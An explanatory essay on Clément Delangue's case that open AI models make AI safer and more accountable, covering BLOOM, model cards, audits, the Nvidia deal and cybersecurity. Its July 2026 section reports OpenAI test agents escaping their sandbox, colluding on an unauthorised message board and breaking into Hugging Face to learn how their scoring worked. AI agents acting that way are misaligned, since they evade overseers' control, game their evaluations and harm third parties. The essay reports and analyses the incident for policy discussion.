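# Clément Delangue's argument that openness makes AI safer and more accountable

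## Delangue, Hugging Face and the forms of openness

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share AI models and datasets. He founded the company in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. He argues that AI is safer when developers publish their models, data and research than when a few companies keep them private. His critics answer that publishing a model also gives it to people who want to misuse it, and that nobody can take it back.

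Politicians and journalists listen to Delangue largely because of Hugging Face's size. Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that its users included more than 18 million developers. When Quartz profiled Delangue in 2023, the site had about a tenth as many models, datasets and applications. Any law on publishing AI models would affect Hugging Face early and directly. Delangue testified to the US Congress in 2023, and AI agents attacked the site in July 2026.

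Hugging Face started without a view on safety, and openness was a product decision before it was a policy position. The company's first product was a chatbot for teenagers. Eifling, in *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a 2023 profile on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, traces the move to openness to October 2018, when Google released BERT, an influential language model that ran only on Google's own machine-learning software. Within a week, Hugging Face's engineers had a version working on the rival software PyTorch, and they gave it away. Researchers took it up quickly, and the founders began to share everything else they had learned in building the chatbot.

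### What a developer can open

A developer can publish some parts of an AI system and withhold others, and each part lets outsiders do something different. The language model BLOOM is a convenient example because its makers published nearly all of it. BigScience, a large research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, built BLOOM and released it in July 2022.

The first form of openness is the release of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds to any input. BLOOM has 176 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run BLOOM on their own machines, ask it as many test questions as they like, examine its internal activity and train it further on new text. The developer cannot cut off their access or quietly replace the model with a new version, so a researcher can repeat a test on the same model a year later. People with the weights can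 also try to train out a model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests.

It is hard to find the cause of a model's behaviour from its weights alone. Suppose BLOOM tends to write "she" when a sentence is about a nurse. An outsider with the weights can measure the tendency and train the model to reduce it, but they need the training data to find out which texts it came from. BLOOM's training text, called ROOTS, runs to about 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and BigScience documented its sources. Piktus and colleagues (2023) later built a search engine for it, *The ROOTS Search Tool*. Researchers can use it to look for the passages behind an odd answer, or to check whether the questions used to test a model were already in the training text. If they were, a good score may show only that the model memorised them.

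With the training code and settings as well, an outsider can in principle repeat the whole training, but few can afford to. Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia processors at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, under a grant worth an estimated 3 million euros. BigScience partly addressed this by publishing intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights from different stages of training that let researchers see when a behaviour first appears without paying for a second run.

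The remaining parts are papers and documentation. Open science means publishing methods and results so that other researchers can check and build on them, and a company can do a fair amount of it without releasing any model. Documentation is the easiest part to publish, but it is the developer's own account, and readers can verify it only as far as the other parts are open.

These differences matter because people use "open source" for very different releases. An open-weights model is released with its weights, but its data and training code may stay secret. A fully open model comes with weights, data, code and documentation. A closed model stays with its developer, and others use it, if at all, through the developer's service. Specialists disagree about where to draw the line. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided that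 an "open source" AI system must come with detailed information about its training data, though not necessarily the data itself. Much of what Delangue says about understanding AI applies best to fully open models. Most well-known "open" models are open-weights only, which makes the claim that outsiders can find out why a model behaves as it does much weaker for them.

### Degrees of release

There is also a range in how a developer releases a system. Solaiman (2023), who worked on policy at Hugging Face, set out six steps in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*:

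| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer reports | Google's PaLM at its announcement in 2022 |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions over time, while the developer watches for misuse | OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection from the user's own software to a model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
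| Downloadable | The weights, with other parts missing | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

In Solaiman's account, each step down the table lets more people examine a system and gives the developer less control over its risks. This position, which came from inside Delangue's company, is more guarded than "open is safer".

Gated access falls in the lower half of the range. Users must ask for permission or agree to conditions before they can download a model. Meta released the largest version of OPT this way in 2022, to researchers who applied, and Hugging Face offers gates as a standard feature to anyone who publishes on its site. A gate controls only the initial download. When Meta gave researchers gated access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, someone posted the weights publicly in about a week.

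Parts of the same release can also differ in how open they are. Anyone can download BLOOM's weights, but users must accept BigScience's ethical charter before they can access many of the datasets in ROOTS.

### BLOOM, its licence and the model card

In 2022 the obvious comparison for BLOOM was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that outsiders could use only through OpenAI's service. BigScience built BLOOM in public, at almost exactly the same size. By its own count, more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries took part, most of them volunteers. The project showed that a group outside the big companies could train and publish a model on that scale if it had access to a state supercomputer. BLOOM soon fell behind newer models, however, so the project left open whether such a group could keep up.

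BigScience did not consider openness enough, so it released BLOOM under a responsible AI licence, or RAIL, which lets people use, modify and share a model but forbids certain harmful uses. BLOOM's licence lists thirteen, including giving medical advice, harassing people, and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who shares a modified version must keep the restrictions. A RAIL is not open source in the traditional sense, because an open-source licence cannot rule out fields of use.

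A licence of this kind can be enforced only through the law, because nothing in BLOOM's weights stops a user from asking for medical advice. The licensor would have to learn of the breach, identify the user and go to court, whereas a company that runs a closed model can block an account the same day. A RAIL probably does influence firms with lawyers and reputations, but it seems unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster.

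The other instrument was the model card, a standard document that states what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and what its known limits and risks are. Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their template has nine parts:

- basic details of the model
- its intended uses, and uses that are out of scope
- the factors that may change its performance, such as the groups of people it will meet or the equipment that captures the input
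- the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them
- the evaluation data
- the training data
- results, broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The seventh part of the card matters most. A system that detects smiles in photographs can have a good average score and still do badly on older men, and readers will see this only if the developer reports results for each group and for combinations of groups. Hugging Face made the card the front page of each model on its site, and in December 2022 it added a new template, a guidebook and a writing tool. Developers write their own cards, though, and may not fill them in well.

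Margaret Mitchell, that paper's first author, had by then joined Hugging Face from Google. Eifling reports that Delangue hired her because he was concerned that machine learning would deepen the biases of existing technology. In a 2021 interview, which Quartz later quoted, Delangue argued that a startup can create far more value by empowering a community than by building a proprietary tool. By 2023 he was talking about risk as well. If users do not understand how the technology is built, he told Eifling, "it creates a lot of risks, a lot of misconceptions." He said that users who thought a model's output was biased against them should report it on a page that Hugging Face's site provides for the purpose.

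The dangers Delangue had in mind were bias, public misunderstanding and control by a few rich companies. He thought worries about artificial general intelligence were misplaced, and said of AI that "it's not Skynet". Openness is a plausible remedy for these dangers, because each gets worse when outsiders cannot see what is going on. His early statements hardly address whether openness also helps against a deliberate attacker.

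### Who gains from openness

Delangue has a large commercial interest in openness. Hugging Face gives most of its service away and makes its money by selling computing power, storage and hosting to businesses that work with open models. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) puts its revenue at about 150 million dollars a year. If governments restricted the release of weights, the company would have less to host. Nvidia appears to have warned its investors about government limits on open-source models, which secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, lists as a new risk factor.

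Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars. The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue and nearly three times its 2023 valuation. Nvidia has its own reasons to want open models to spread. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, people who download a model usually run it on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also developing their own chips, which Hajdari (2026), in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, counts among the pressures behind the deal.

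A year earlier, Hugging Face reportedly refused a 500 million dollar investment from Nvidia. According to a Financial Times report cited in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), the company refused because Nvidia would have become its largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Delangue has not confirmed the offer, and said that reporting on the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality". If the report is right, the founders sold the whole company in 2026, a year after rejecting a minority stake as too great a threat to its independence.

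In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), Delangue explained that open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility. He said that he had approached Huang himself, that all three founders would stay, and that Hugging Face would remain a neutral platform inside Nvidia. Huang promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia's hardware and that the site would keep supporting models "from every model builder".

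Eric Hartford, who makes an open-weights model called Dolphin, doubts that Hugging Face can stay neutral. The company maintains Transformers, a code library that Hartford calls the gatekeeper for model releases. He told Forlini that, under Nvidia, the people who run it will have a reason to favour Nvidia over its competitors because of "the dynamics of ownership", even without a conspiracy.

People usually answer a worry like this by pointing out that anyone can copy open-source code and leave, and the licence for Transformers does allow anyone to copy it and develop it separately. Models that people have already downloaded also stay with them whatever Nvidia does. The threat of a mass departure should put some limit on how far a new owner can tilt the software. It does less to protect the site, which is valuable because 18 million developers already look there first, and copying the code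 does not bring them along. A slight tilt, such as a change in which models the site shows first, might never annoy enough people to make them leave.

The sale has not closed, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. Huang had signed the promise of neutrality, but when he resigned in November he was no longer in a position to keep it. Delangue publicly restated his commitment to open-source AI after the resignation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as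 Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

The closed laboratories have a financial interest in the opposite position. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and a free model of similar quality lowers the price they can charge. Fortune described open developers as increasingly closing the gap with them. A rule against publishing the weights of very capable models would remove some of that competition, whatever its effect on safety, so the laboratories' warnings deserve the same skepticism as Delangue's assurances.

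Some companies have a financial interest in both open and closed models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all invested in Hugging Face by 2023, according to Quartz. The closed laboratories are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and in the CNBC interview about buying Hugging Face, Huang recommended that people use closed models as much as they can.

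## The argument that outsiders can check open models

Delangue made his fullest early case for openness to the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on June 22, 2023. He argued that openness makes AI safer because it lets people outside a company check what the company has built. Two weeks before the hearing, VentureBeat reported, senators had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA, which they feared people would use for spam, fraud and malware. Delangue answered such fears in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) and in spoken exchanges printed in the committee's hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

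Delangue wrote that people with access to a model and its training data can better understand the system, audit it and reduce its risks. When only the developer has access, he argued, problems such as "illegal and harmful data" in the training set can stay hidden, and outsiders can't press the company to fix them. Later in 2023 he told TIME, "Regulators can't regulate something that they don't understand." He thought the biggest risk to society was that a few profit-seeking companies would hold both the power and the understanding.

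Delangue told the committee that when developers share models and datasets, outsiders report biases that the original builders might not see. Rumman Chowdhury, who testified beside him and had run an AI ethics team at Twitter, gave an example. Twitter once let the public examine the model it used to crop photos. People found that adding a single dot could change the crop, and that the model tended to crop out people in camouflage because they blended into the background. By Chowdhury's account in the hearing record, a team full of PhDs had not thought of either problem.

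Outsiders with the same weights can also repeat each other's tests, which guards against mistakes by the auditor as well as by the developer.

This argument assumes that someone will examine the models. Openness allows audits but doesn't fund them, and there are many models to audit. Delangue told the committee that users had added 5,000 to Hugging Face in the previous week alone.

### Documentation and misuse

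Access to a model does not tell an outsider what its developer intended or had already tested, so Delangue asked for documentation as well. In his written testimony he gave three reasons:

- It encourages responsible development, because writing down heavy risks discourages a developer from going further in an unsafe direction.
- It makes researchers and developers consider values and priorities that they might otherwise overlook.
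- It leaves a paper trail for review.

Delangue wanted documentation to cover datasets and governance as well as models, including who funded the work. His example was Hugging Face, which had over 250,000 model cards on its site. The hope that documentation will discourage dangerous work seems optimistic, since developers can leave out any risk they expect would cause trouble if disclosed.

Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and said that every system, open or closed, needs measures against misuse. His remedies were documentation, gated access, moderation and licences that forbid harmful uses. Hugging Face's *Written evidence (LLM0019)* to the UK Parliament similarly calls for "many types of safeguards". Neither he nor the company asked developers to publish everything to everyone. Delangue told TIME that one advantage of the company's site was that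 developers could use it to share a model with only a subset of people.

Gates and licences work best on people who care about the rules, as the LLaMA leak showed. Licences also tend to become more permissive as people adapt models, often in breach of the original terms. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found this in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* by tracing the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

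Hugging Face has more direct control over moderation because it hosts the tools. In July 2026, WIRED reported that the site had a problem with deepfake nudes. Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to Delangue. It asked who was responsible for preventing misuse of the apps hosted on the site, and how people could report that someone had used one to make such images of them.

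### The watermarking research

Delangue offered Congress two main pieces of evidence that openness helps safety. The first was research at the University of Maryland on watermarking, a way of hiding a signal in AI-written text so that software can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested their method on OPT, Meta's open-weights model, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

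A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next one at random, favouring high scores. Before the pick, the Maryland method uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The method then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The text still reads normally, but it contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

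Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing *T* tokens without knowing the rule should use about *T*/2 green ones. With *G* green tokens in the text, the test statistic is

*z* = 2(*G* − *T*/2) / √*T*

The researchers treated a text as watermarked when *z* passed 4, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A 200-token passage needs about 128 green tokens to reach that threshold. Passages from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages.

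Delangue was right that access made this work possible. To insert the watermark, the researchers had to change the model's scores before it chose each token. They could do that because they ran OPT on their own machines, rather than using a service that returned only finished text. Other researchers can also download OPT and check the 98.4% figure.

The watermark research is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used an open model to develop the watermark, but they designed it for "proprietary language models", and it works better on those. A company that runs a closed model can watermark everything the model writes, whereas someone running open weights can leave the watermark out.

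The same group's follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which Delangue also linked to, mostly used LLaMA. The researchers asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked text to remove the signal, and could still usually detect it after examining about 800 tokens. They used LLaMA under a research-only licence, so restricted access was enough for this work.

### Stanford's scores

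Delangue's second piece of evidence was a week old. On June 14, 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the EU's AI Act, and the next day Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, published scores for ten developers and their main models. The Stanford team took 12 of the draft's 22 requirements for such models and gave each developer 0 to 4 points on each, so the maximum was 48. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) and Tech Brew (2023) reported these totals among others:

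| Model or developer | Release | Points out of 48 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Fully open | 36 | 75% |
| Google's PaLM 2 | Closed | 27 | 56% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Closed | 25 | 52% |
| Meta's LLaMA | Open weights, gated | 21 | 44% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 7 | 15% |
| Aleph Alpha | Closed | 5 | 10% |

Delangue wrote that BLOOM's makers were the only ones "to score above 75%", but they scored exactly 75%, and the Stanford team had written "at least 75%". This small slip matters less than his spoken claim to the committee that Stanford had found BLOOM "the most compliant model with the EU AI Act". There was no Act to comply with yet, since the EU reached political agreement on it only in December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). Bommasani and colleagues also said they had left out a few of the most substantive requirements because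 they could not judge them from public information.

The scores do support the narrower claim that open developers were much better at disclosing their data and computing resources. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got 19 out of 20 points in these areas. Closed developers did better on requirements about deployment, where Google got 11 out of 12. The Stanford team also calculated that a developer matching the better of BLOOM and GPT-4 on every requirement would score 42. This means that GPT-4 beat BLOOM by a total of six points on some requirements and lost to it by a total of 17 on others.

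LLaMA's weights were released to selected researchers, but it scored below both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, so releasing weights did not by itself ensure a good score. The Stanford team suggested that open releases often come from organisations that already care about transparency, which would partly explain why BLOOM did well.

A high disclosure score is weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer can earn points for reporting how much energy it used in training, which doesn't affect whether the model helps a fraudster. It can also fully disclose a serious weakness without fixing it. Kevin Klyman, a member of the Stanford team, told Axios that developers often do not disclose how well their safety measures work, and that "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". His comment fits Delangue's complaint about closed systems, but it is no reason to think that BLOOM was the safest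 model in the table.

### LAION-5B

The best test of Delangue's claim about hidden illegal data came six months after he testified and involved LAION-5B, an open dataset that the German non-profit LAION had published in March 2022. It lists about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. US law generally forbids even researchers to possess such images, so Thiel could not download them to check. He started with entries that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe and sent the links to a service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Child-protection specialists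 in Canada checked the matches. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside specialists confirmed 1,008.

That is about one suspected entry in every 1.8 million. An auditor who received a sample of 100,000 images would very likely have found none. Thiel needed the whole list, which LAION had published. Outsiders can't run the same search on a closed image generator's private training data, so they don't know what it would find. This is strong evidence for Delangue's view that secrecy can hide illegal data.

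But it took 21 months, and there had been a warning. In 2021, before LAION published this much larger dataset, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported in *Multimodal datasets* that they had found pornography, images of rape and racist material in its earlier one.

The correction was also incomplete. LAION withdrew the dataset at once, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. But it could not reach the people who had already downloaded the images, some of whom unknowingly had illegal material on their disks, or change the models they had trained. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, which had published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, took it down in August 2024, but other users uploaded a copy to the same site.

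Openness made it possible to find the illegal images, but it also helped spread them and made them hard to recall. A closed developer that found such images in its data could delete them and retrain the one model it runs, but it could also say nothing, and outsiders would have no way to know.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders can check only what developers publish, and developers often publish less than Delangue's argument assumes. Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied model cards on Hugging Face in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. Fewer than half of the models had a card, though those that did accounted for about nine tenths of downloads. About three quarters of the cards included information about training, but only about 17% covered the model's limitations, 15% its evaluation and 2% its environmental impact.

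Developers were therefore leaving blank the parts an auditor would want most. Writing a card without a section on limitations does little to make a developer consider neglected values, and it leaves little record for others to check. The 250,000 cards that Delangue cited to Congress show that the format had spread widely, but not how much information the cards contain.

The problem does not seem to be going away. Laufer and colleagues found in 2025 that model cards get shorter as people adapt one model from another, and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. In the same year, Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* to show that open-weights models had overtaken models that also disclose their training data. People were therefore increasingly downloading models whose data they could not check.

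The large developers have also become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though stricter criteria may account for some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using a model.

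IBM releases open weights, which helps Delangue's case. But Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released them too, and all three scored poorly.

### Auditing a model without publishing it

Delangue's examples show why some outsiders need deep access to AI systems, but not that everyone does. A regulator can inspect a closed model without its developer posting the weights online, and a law could require a company to let specialists search its training data as Thiel searched LAION-5B.

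Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) worked out much of this alternative in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They agree with Delangue that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read the answers. They think auditors should also be able to examine the model's weights and internal activity, and to see training data, documentation and the developer's test results. But the developer can provide this access on its own premises, or through a connection that lets auditors run experiments without copying the weights.

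An invited auditor can in some ways learn more than someone who downloads a model. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how the model was trained. Someone who downloads open weights can also read the model's reasoning but cannot make the developer answer questions about training.

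The developer usually chooses the auditor and sets the terms. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Readers cannot know what a less cooperative company would have cut, or which auditors it would never have invited. Chowdhury warned the House committee in 2023 that companies typically held such tests in private and shared the results at their own discretion.

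Researchers who test a closed model without an invitation take a risk. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) called for legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a shared channel for sending reports to every developer affected. With an open model, anyone can test the weights on their own computer and publish what they find without a company's permission.

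Other researchers want to make invited audits harder for developers to control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that public transparency is not enough, because some details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential. They propose four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. At the higher levels, an auditor would see far more than any open developer publishes. The developer's power over the auditor would remain a problem unless someone else appointed the auditor. In 2023, Chowdhury pointed to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as one model for this. It gives outside researchers a legal route to data held by large online platforms.

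If governments built such a system for AI, it would address most of Delangue's point about regulators, who need to see inside a model themselves but do not need the public to see inside it. It would do less to address his point about unexpected faults, because an appointed auditor looks for the problems named in the contract. A regulator would probably not hire someone to check whether a photo-cropping model crops out people in camouflage.

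## How the argument moved from outside audit to defence, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Delangue's main reason for openness was that outsiders could find faults in a model. By mid-2026 it was that people need powerful models of their own to defend against attackers who already have them. The change is hard to date exactly, partly because he never dropped the earlier argument. In *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, a POLITICO Tech podcast episode from when Washington was considering new rules, he argued that open-source AI was safe and was needed to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power.

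By December 2025 the power of a few companies had become his main worry. He said in Relentless' *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025), a podcast interview, that people should be scared of a world where only a few companies can do AI. He thought AI tends towards concentration because it takes so much money, talent and computing power, and that open models counter this by giving startups, non-profits and governments something to build on. He still argued for inspection, saying that when people can see how a system works, they worry less about science fiction and more about real problems such as bias.

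Delangue also worried that China was starting to dominate open-source AI. He found it "scary" that American startups might build on Chinese models, with Chinese biases embedded in them. Seven months later, his company turned to a Chinese model in an emergency.

### The argument from cybersecurity

In spring 2026 Delangue set out the newer argument to Turing Post, an AI newsletter. He said that restricting a model to a few people increases "the asymmetry of power and capability", because they get something powerful while defenders get nothing. The model might leak, or a hostile group might build its own. In his account, security depends on having more defenders than attackers, making attacks cost more than defence, and repairing systems quickly after a successful attack. He thought open source helped with all three, and treated it as common knowledge that developers patch open-source software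 much faster than proprietary software.

The comparison with patching doesn't carry over easily to AI models. Publishing a program's code lets many people look for holes in the same code that attackers target, and the maintainers can fix a hole for everyone who updates. A hacker with an open-weights model uses it to attack something else, so publishing the model gives defenders the same tool but doesn't repair the target. Delangue therefore needs a further claim, that defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model. He said only that defenders "usually have a way to counter attackers" when the balance is even.

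On June 29, 2026, Delangue returned to his earlier argument for outside audit. Earlier that month, the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had heard that someone had got around Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), Delangue said it was fair for the government to want more transparency. He argued that a closed model's safeguards make it hard for people using the developer's service to find out what the model can do, whereas open models are "really easy to evaluate".

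In the same interview he asked for lighter rules on open models, because the most dangerous capabilities were in the leading closed laboratories and most open models were smaller. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Turing Post. Open models can help defenders match an attacker who has the strongest models only if they are about as capable, and in that case they no longer deserve lighter rules for being weaker.

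| When | Danger he named | What openness would do | Documentation, gates and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Congress | Faults that only the developer could find | Let outsiders inspect and correct models | Recommended all three |
| December 2025, Relentless | Only a few companies able to build AI | Give everyone else models to build on | Not a theme |
| Spring 2026, Turing Post | Defenders with weaker tools than attackers; concentration of power | Spread capabilities more evenly | Criticised restricted releases |
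| June 2026, Bloomberg | Closed models that governments can't assess | Make models easy to test | Not mentioned |

The last column does not show that Delangue gave up on these measures. His interviewers asked about robots, competition and regulation, and few were likely to ask about model cards. He also still wasn't asking everyone to publish everything. He told Turing Post that it was fine for a company to keep its large model private and publish a paper, a small model or part of a dataset.

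His view of restricted release seems to have changed. He listed gated access among his remedies for misuse in 2023, but in 2026 he said that "small restricted releases" often give a "fake impression of control and safety". He may have meant only the access programmes that large laboratories run, since he had just criticised the marketing around one of them, Project Glasswing. But he objected partly because models leak, which also applies to gated models on Hugging Face.

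### The July 2026 attack

Less than two weeks after the Bloomberg interview, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. Some of the agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they took about 17,600 actions against the company, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

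Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was behind it. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on July 20 OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, and it acknowledged this publicly the next day. The programmer Simon Willison writes that OpenAI found out when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

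In August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' services, but these blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says this let the team reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys in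 hours, when the work would usually take days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Delangue took this as support for his general case. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini, and he argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. His company was more careful. In its disclosure, it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, went further than either, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The argument was immediately useful in politics because, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*,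 the administration was then weighing a ban on open-source models.

Sacks's conclusion leaves out that a lack of safeguards had helped cause the attack, even though safeguards later got in the way of the investigation. OpenAI had run the test without the protections it puts around its public products. When it later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

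GLM 5.2 clearly helped Hugging Face understand the intrusion, but it is less clear how much the model helped stop it. The company's monitoring, which also uses AI, had already flagged the intrusion, and staff ended it with fairly ordinary measures, such as closing the security hole, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. The disclosure includes no estimate of the damage a slower analysis would have allowed.

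Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped to run a large model at short notice. Under its post, one reader asked whether organisations without a server full of expensive chips could do the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would be enough. Even if that is right, an organisation would have to buy them, set them up and learn to use the model before an attack.

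In a CBS interview on August 2, Delangue argued that holding back advanced models would not solve the security problem. Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes him as saying "These problems happened on unreleased models". He was right that secrecy had not contained this one. But a company that plans to publish a model's weights also trains and tests it in private first, and its agents could escape in the same way. Publishing the OpenAI model would not have helped either. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack, an internal research prototype, afterwards. If it had been on Hugging Face's site, anyone could have run it without safeguards.

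### Whether vetted access would have been enough

Hugging Face needed a model that would examine malicious code, and it did not want to send the evidence to another company. An open-weight model met both needs. A closed laboratory can meet the first need by checking who the defenders are and relaxing its restrictions for them.

OpenAI (2026) responded on July 21 by announcing that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. If Hugging Face had joined a month earlier, OpenAI's models would probably have analysed the log. Vetted access has a large advantage over publishing weights because it helps defenders without also giving attackers the model.

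A trusted access programme would still have required Hugging Face to send the log outside the company. The recipient might have been OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the attack. That was an unusual coincidence and a poor basis for general policy, but a company investigating a break-in has good reasons to keep the evidence to itself, even with trusted access.

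Vetting also takes time, and the laboratory decides who passes. Hugging Face is famous and would pass easily, but a small hospital might not think of applying until it was under attack, and a company in a country the US government distrusts might never qualify. Governments can also block access, as they did in June when the export controls took two Anthropic models out of circulation. These problems are the strongest support for Delangue's remark about permission. In a statement included in OpenAI's announcement, he asked for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which is much broader than any application scheme is likely to provide.

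So vetted access would have solved Hugging Face's most urgent problem, and it may be enough for most large companies. For everyone else, an open model is a valuable backup. But the model Hugging Face used was already public and good enough for the job, so the company's experience is a reason to keep models like GLM 5.2 available but is little help in deciding whether developers should publish stronger ones.

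### Disclosure and the Security Council

After the attack, Delangue also demanded information. On July 25 he wrote on X that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Eight days later, on CBS, he called for a law requiring all companies to disclose attacks by AI agents.

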